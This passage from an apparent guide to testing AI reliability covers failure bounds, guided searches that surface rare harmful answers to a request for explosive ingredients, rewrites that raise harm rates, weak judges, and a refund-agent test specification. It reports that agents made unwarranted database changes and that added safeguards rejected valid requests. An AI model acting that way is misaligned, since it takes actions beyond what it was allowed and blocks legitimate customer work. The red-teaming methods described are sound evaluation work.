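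People can check the noise scale by labeling a random sample of noisy inputs without seeing the system's answers. If they can't name the sign in 20 of 100 noisy photographs, a 1% limit on misreadings makes no sense at that scale.

### Failures that the sample never contains

A test can also have no failures because it never samples the inputs or responses that cause them. Nazeri and colleagues asked a Llama model with 3 billion parameters for the ingredients of an explosive and counted a response as harmful if it contained any of three chemical names. With 1,000 tokens, enough for fewer than 100 responses, plain sampling produced no harmful ones. At one temperature setting, the Clopper–Pearson interval for the rate of harmful responses ran from 0 to 4.9%. More trials without a harmful response would lower the upper limit but leave the lower limit at zero.

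They then guided the search toward harmful responses. Like BEAVER, their method builds a tree of possible responses, but it extends the branches that look most likely to become harmful, based on how the model's internal state compares with its states for known harmful and harmless responses. Whenever a branch becomes harmful, the method adds that branch's exact probability to a running total. The total can't exceed the true probability of harm, even if the guidance is poor, so it is a proven lower limit. With the same budget, this limit reached about 6 in 10 million.

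Plain sampling would need about 1.7 million responses on average to find one failure at that rate. The guided search proves that a harmful response is possible and produces an example that developers can use in training. The search doesn't lower the upper limit, so the true probability could still be anywhere from 0.00006% to 4.9%. Each result covers only one prompt and one judge, and this judge would flag even a warning that named one of the chemicals.

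Rare failures matter when a model answers many requests. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to five small open models. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when it gave only its most likely response, but 74% when it gave 10,000 randomly sampled responses to each request and any harmful one counted. Some of these may be errors by the judge that classified the responses, since a judge that wrongly flags one response in 10,000 would flag at least one for 63% of requests. But the same judge flagged harmful answers to only 17.9% of requests for Olmo-3-7B, so a constant error rate can't explain most of the 74%.

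The number of samples also affected which model looked safer. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B when each request was sampled only a few times, but to more requests when each was sampled over 1,000 times.

Angell and colleagues estimate rare probabilities by drawing responses from an altered, less safe copy of the model and correcting for the change. If the copy is 100 times as likely as the original to produce a particular harmful response, that response counts as one hundredth of a failure. The method matched plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. Unlike the guided search, it gives an estimate rather than a proven limit.

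They used this method to test 25 ordinary rewrites of each request. For one request, the estimated probability of a harmful answer from Llama-3.1-8B rose from about one in 8 million for the original wording to 28% for the worst rewrite. If a perturbation model drew all 25 rewrites equally often, the failure probability would be at least 1.1%. A smoothed test can find a serious weakness that thousands of trials on the original wording would miss, if the generator produces a rewrite that exposes it.

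When testers know of a dangerous event, they can force it to happen. Suppose a payment confirmation gets lost in one run in 10,000, and the agent may then pay twice. A test of 1,000 ordinary runs would probably miss this. Testers can drop the confirmation on purpose in 300 runs, measure the fraction in which the agent pays twice, and multiply by one in 10,000 to estimate how often lost confirmations cause double payments in ordinary runs.

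### Another distribution, or another system

A reviewer should repeat the test with a second, equally defensible distribution. In *PRBench*, the ResNet-18 trained on uniform noise failed 9.1% of the time under uniform noise at 0.08, but 17.5% under Gaussian noise with the same nominal scale. It would therefore meet a 10% failure limit under uniform noise but not under Gaussian noise. The version trained against attacks failed 2.1% and 3.3% of the time, so it would meet the limit in both tests.

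Two generators with the same nominal scale can add different amounts of noise, so the reviewer should first match them on something measurable, such as the standard deviation. If the verdict still reverses, the result depends on the choice of generator, which the evidence doesn't settle. This happened with the tool-choosing agent whose limit more than doubled with a different generator. The developer should then publish both results or require the system to pass both tests.

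The guarantee may also apply to a different system from the one people use, since a smoothing certificate covers only the smoothed classifier. According to *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026), useful certificates usually require a base model trained on noisy data, which lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs. A company may therefore prefer to ship an ordinary model. The reviewer can ask how many times the product runs its model per request, because a product that runs it only once isn't using the smoothed classifier.

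Some products check each input as it arrives and reject it if they can't certify the answer. *Degradation Attacks on Certifiably Robust Neural Networks* (Leino, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) shows that an attacker can use small changes to make such a system reject inputs it would have classified correctly. The guarantee against wrong answers still holds, but the system becomes less useful, so the reviewer also needs the rejection rate.

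### Stating the scope

Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026) give a good example of a stated scope in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*. They prove limits on how often a judge mislabels a chatbot's responses as safe or unsafe. The limits apply only while the chatbot's weights, its method of choosing words, its standing instructions and the distribution of prompts stay the same. Any change that affects the distribution of prompts or responses requires computing new limits. This scope is narrow, but users can check most of it against their own system.

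The same work also includes an example of a vacuous bound. Its limit combines the judge's error rate on labeled examples with a penalty for how complex the changes made to the judge in training are. With a standard training method, the penalty was so large that the limit was 100%, even with about 300,000 examples. With much simpler changes, the limit on those examples fell to between 16.9% and 22.6%.

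The lower figures do rule something out, but they are averages over all prompts and far too high for some purposes. For example, a judge that may be wrong 17% of the time can't support a claim that a chatbot fails less than 1% of the time.

### A specification for a refund agent

The following specification is for an agent that handles refunds for an online shop. The shop and its numbers are invented.

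| Item | Specification |
|---|---|
| System | Agent version 4.2, with its model, instructions, tools, retry rules and sampling settings as deployed |
| Condition | The agent pays exactly the refund that the written policy requires, to the right customer and only once, or nothing if no refund is due. An improper payment counts as a failure even if the agent later reverses it |
| Starting inputs | 20 written cases, 10 with a refund due and 10 without, each with an order record and a correct outcome fixed in advance |
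| Perturbation model | A simulated customer words the request and replies to questions. Tools fail as they did in service records. The agent makes its usual random choices |
| Source | Six months of customer messages and service records. A seventh month, held out, checks the forecast |
| Scale | Faults as frequent and as long as in the records. Simulator temperature of 1, fixed before the test |
| δ | 0.3% for each case |
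| α | 5% for the whole list |
| Judge | A program compares every payment with the correct outcome. People who can't see the results check 500 conversations to confirm that the customer still asks for the refund described in the case |
| Comparison systems | A do-nothing agent, an agent that refunds everybody, and an old version that sometimes paid twice. All three must fail |
| Exclusions | Customers who search for failures, languages other than English, outages longer than any in the records, new policies and new tools |

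Dividing α among the 20 cases leaves 0.25% for each. Each case then needs 2,000 failure-free runs to bring its limit down to 0.3%, so the whole test takes 40,000 runs. As with invalid paraphrases, any invalid conversations would raise the limit slightly, so the tester would need more runs.

The judge checks payments because a polite conversation can end in an improper payment. Rabanser and colleagues describe a similar rule in τ-bench, where an agent succeeds only if the final database matches the expected outcome. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) ran agents based on two older models through 2,160 customer-service conversations on τ²-bench. Without added safeguards, the agents changed the database when they should have left it alone in 19.3% of airline conversations and 0.8% of retail ones.

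People reviewed a sample of 120 conversations and confirmed 11 such cases. A language model that judged the transcripts passed 10 or all 11 of these cases, depending on the information it received. A simple program that checked whether an expected change had happened caught all 11, which is unsurprising because their definition included an unexpected change.

A fairer comparison uses all 53 conversations in which people thought the agent had made the wrong decision about changing data. The language-model judges caught 6 to 9 of these, the simple program caught 24, and comparing the final database with the correct one caught 40. The main judge gave the same verdict twice in 98.2% of conversations but missed most of these cases, so its consistency is not evidence of accuracy.

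A guarantee can mean little if the judge that marks failures is weak. If a judge recognizes only one failure in ten, 1,000 runs without a marked failure limit the true failure rate to about 3%, compared with 0.3% for a judge that catches every failure. Frequent agreement with people can make even a trivial judge look competent. In Im's study, always answering "compliant" would have matched people's verdicts on policy compliance an estimated 69% of the time, slightly more often than any of the four automatic methods did.

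### What 1,000 clean runs show

Suppose the tester has run one case, a broken kettle with a refund due, 1,000 times without a failure. The 95% upper limit on its failure probability is then 0.3%. If the shop handles 100,000 conversations like this a day, the test is consistent with anywhere from zero to about 300 failures a day. Lowering the limit to one failure a day would take about 300,000 clean runs.

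Spreading the 1,000 runs evenly over all 20 cases would give the same 0.3% limit for the average case. But each case would have only 50 runs, so the limit for each individual case would be about 11%. An agent that mishandles one case 1% of the time and never mishandles the others would have about a 60% chance of completing the test without a failure.

Repeated attempts weaken the limit further. If a customer starts 100 conversations in search of an improper refund, the limit could rise from 0.3% to 30% under the density-ratio bound, or to about 26% if the attempts are independent. Neither figure applies to a customer who studies the agent's replies and designs a message to exploit them.

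If version 4.2 passes the full test, the specification supports some claims about it but not others.

| Claim | Supported? |
|---|---|
| The agent fails each listed case at most 0.3% of the time under the stated noise | Yes, with 95% confidence |
| The same limit holds for any mixture of the 20 cases | Yes, because an average can't exceed its highest part |
| At most about 300 of tomorrow's 100,000 refund conversations will fail on average | Only if the cases, customers and faults match those in the test |
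| The agent copes well with tool faults | Only if enough runs contained faults and few of those failed |
| The agent never pays an improper refund | No |
| The agent resists fraud | No, because the specification excludes people who search for failures |
| The agent is polite and protects private data | No, because the judge checks only payments |
| Version 4.3 is equally reliable | No, it needs its own test |

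A new version needs its own test even if the only change is an added safeguard. Im tried three safeguards, including one that checked the evidence before each change to the database, and found no significant reduction in improper changes. In the conversations Im traced, the safeguards read a summary that left out facts such as the order status and whether the customer had proved their identity, so they rejected valid requests.
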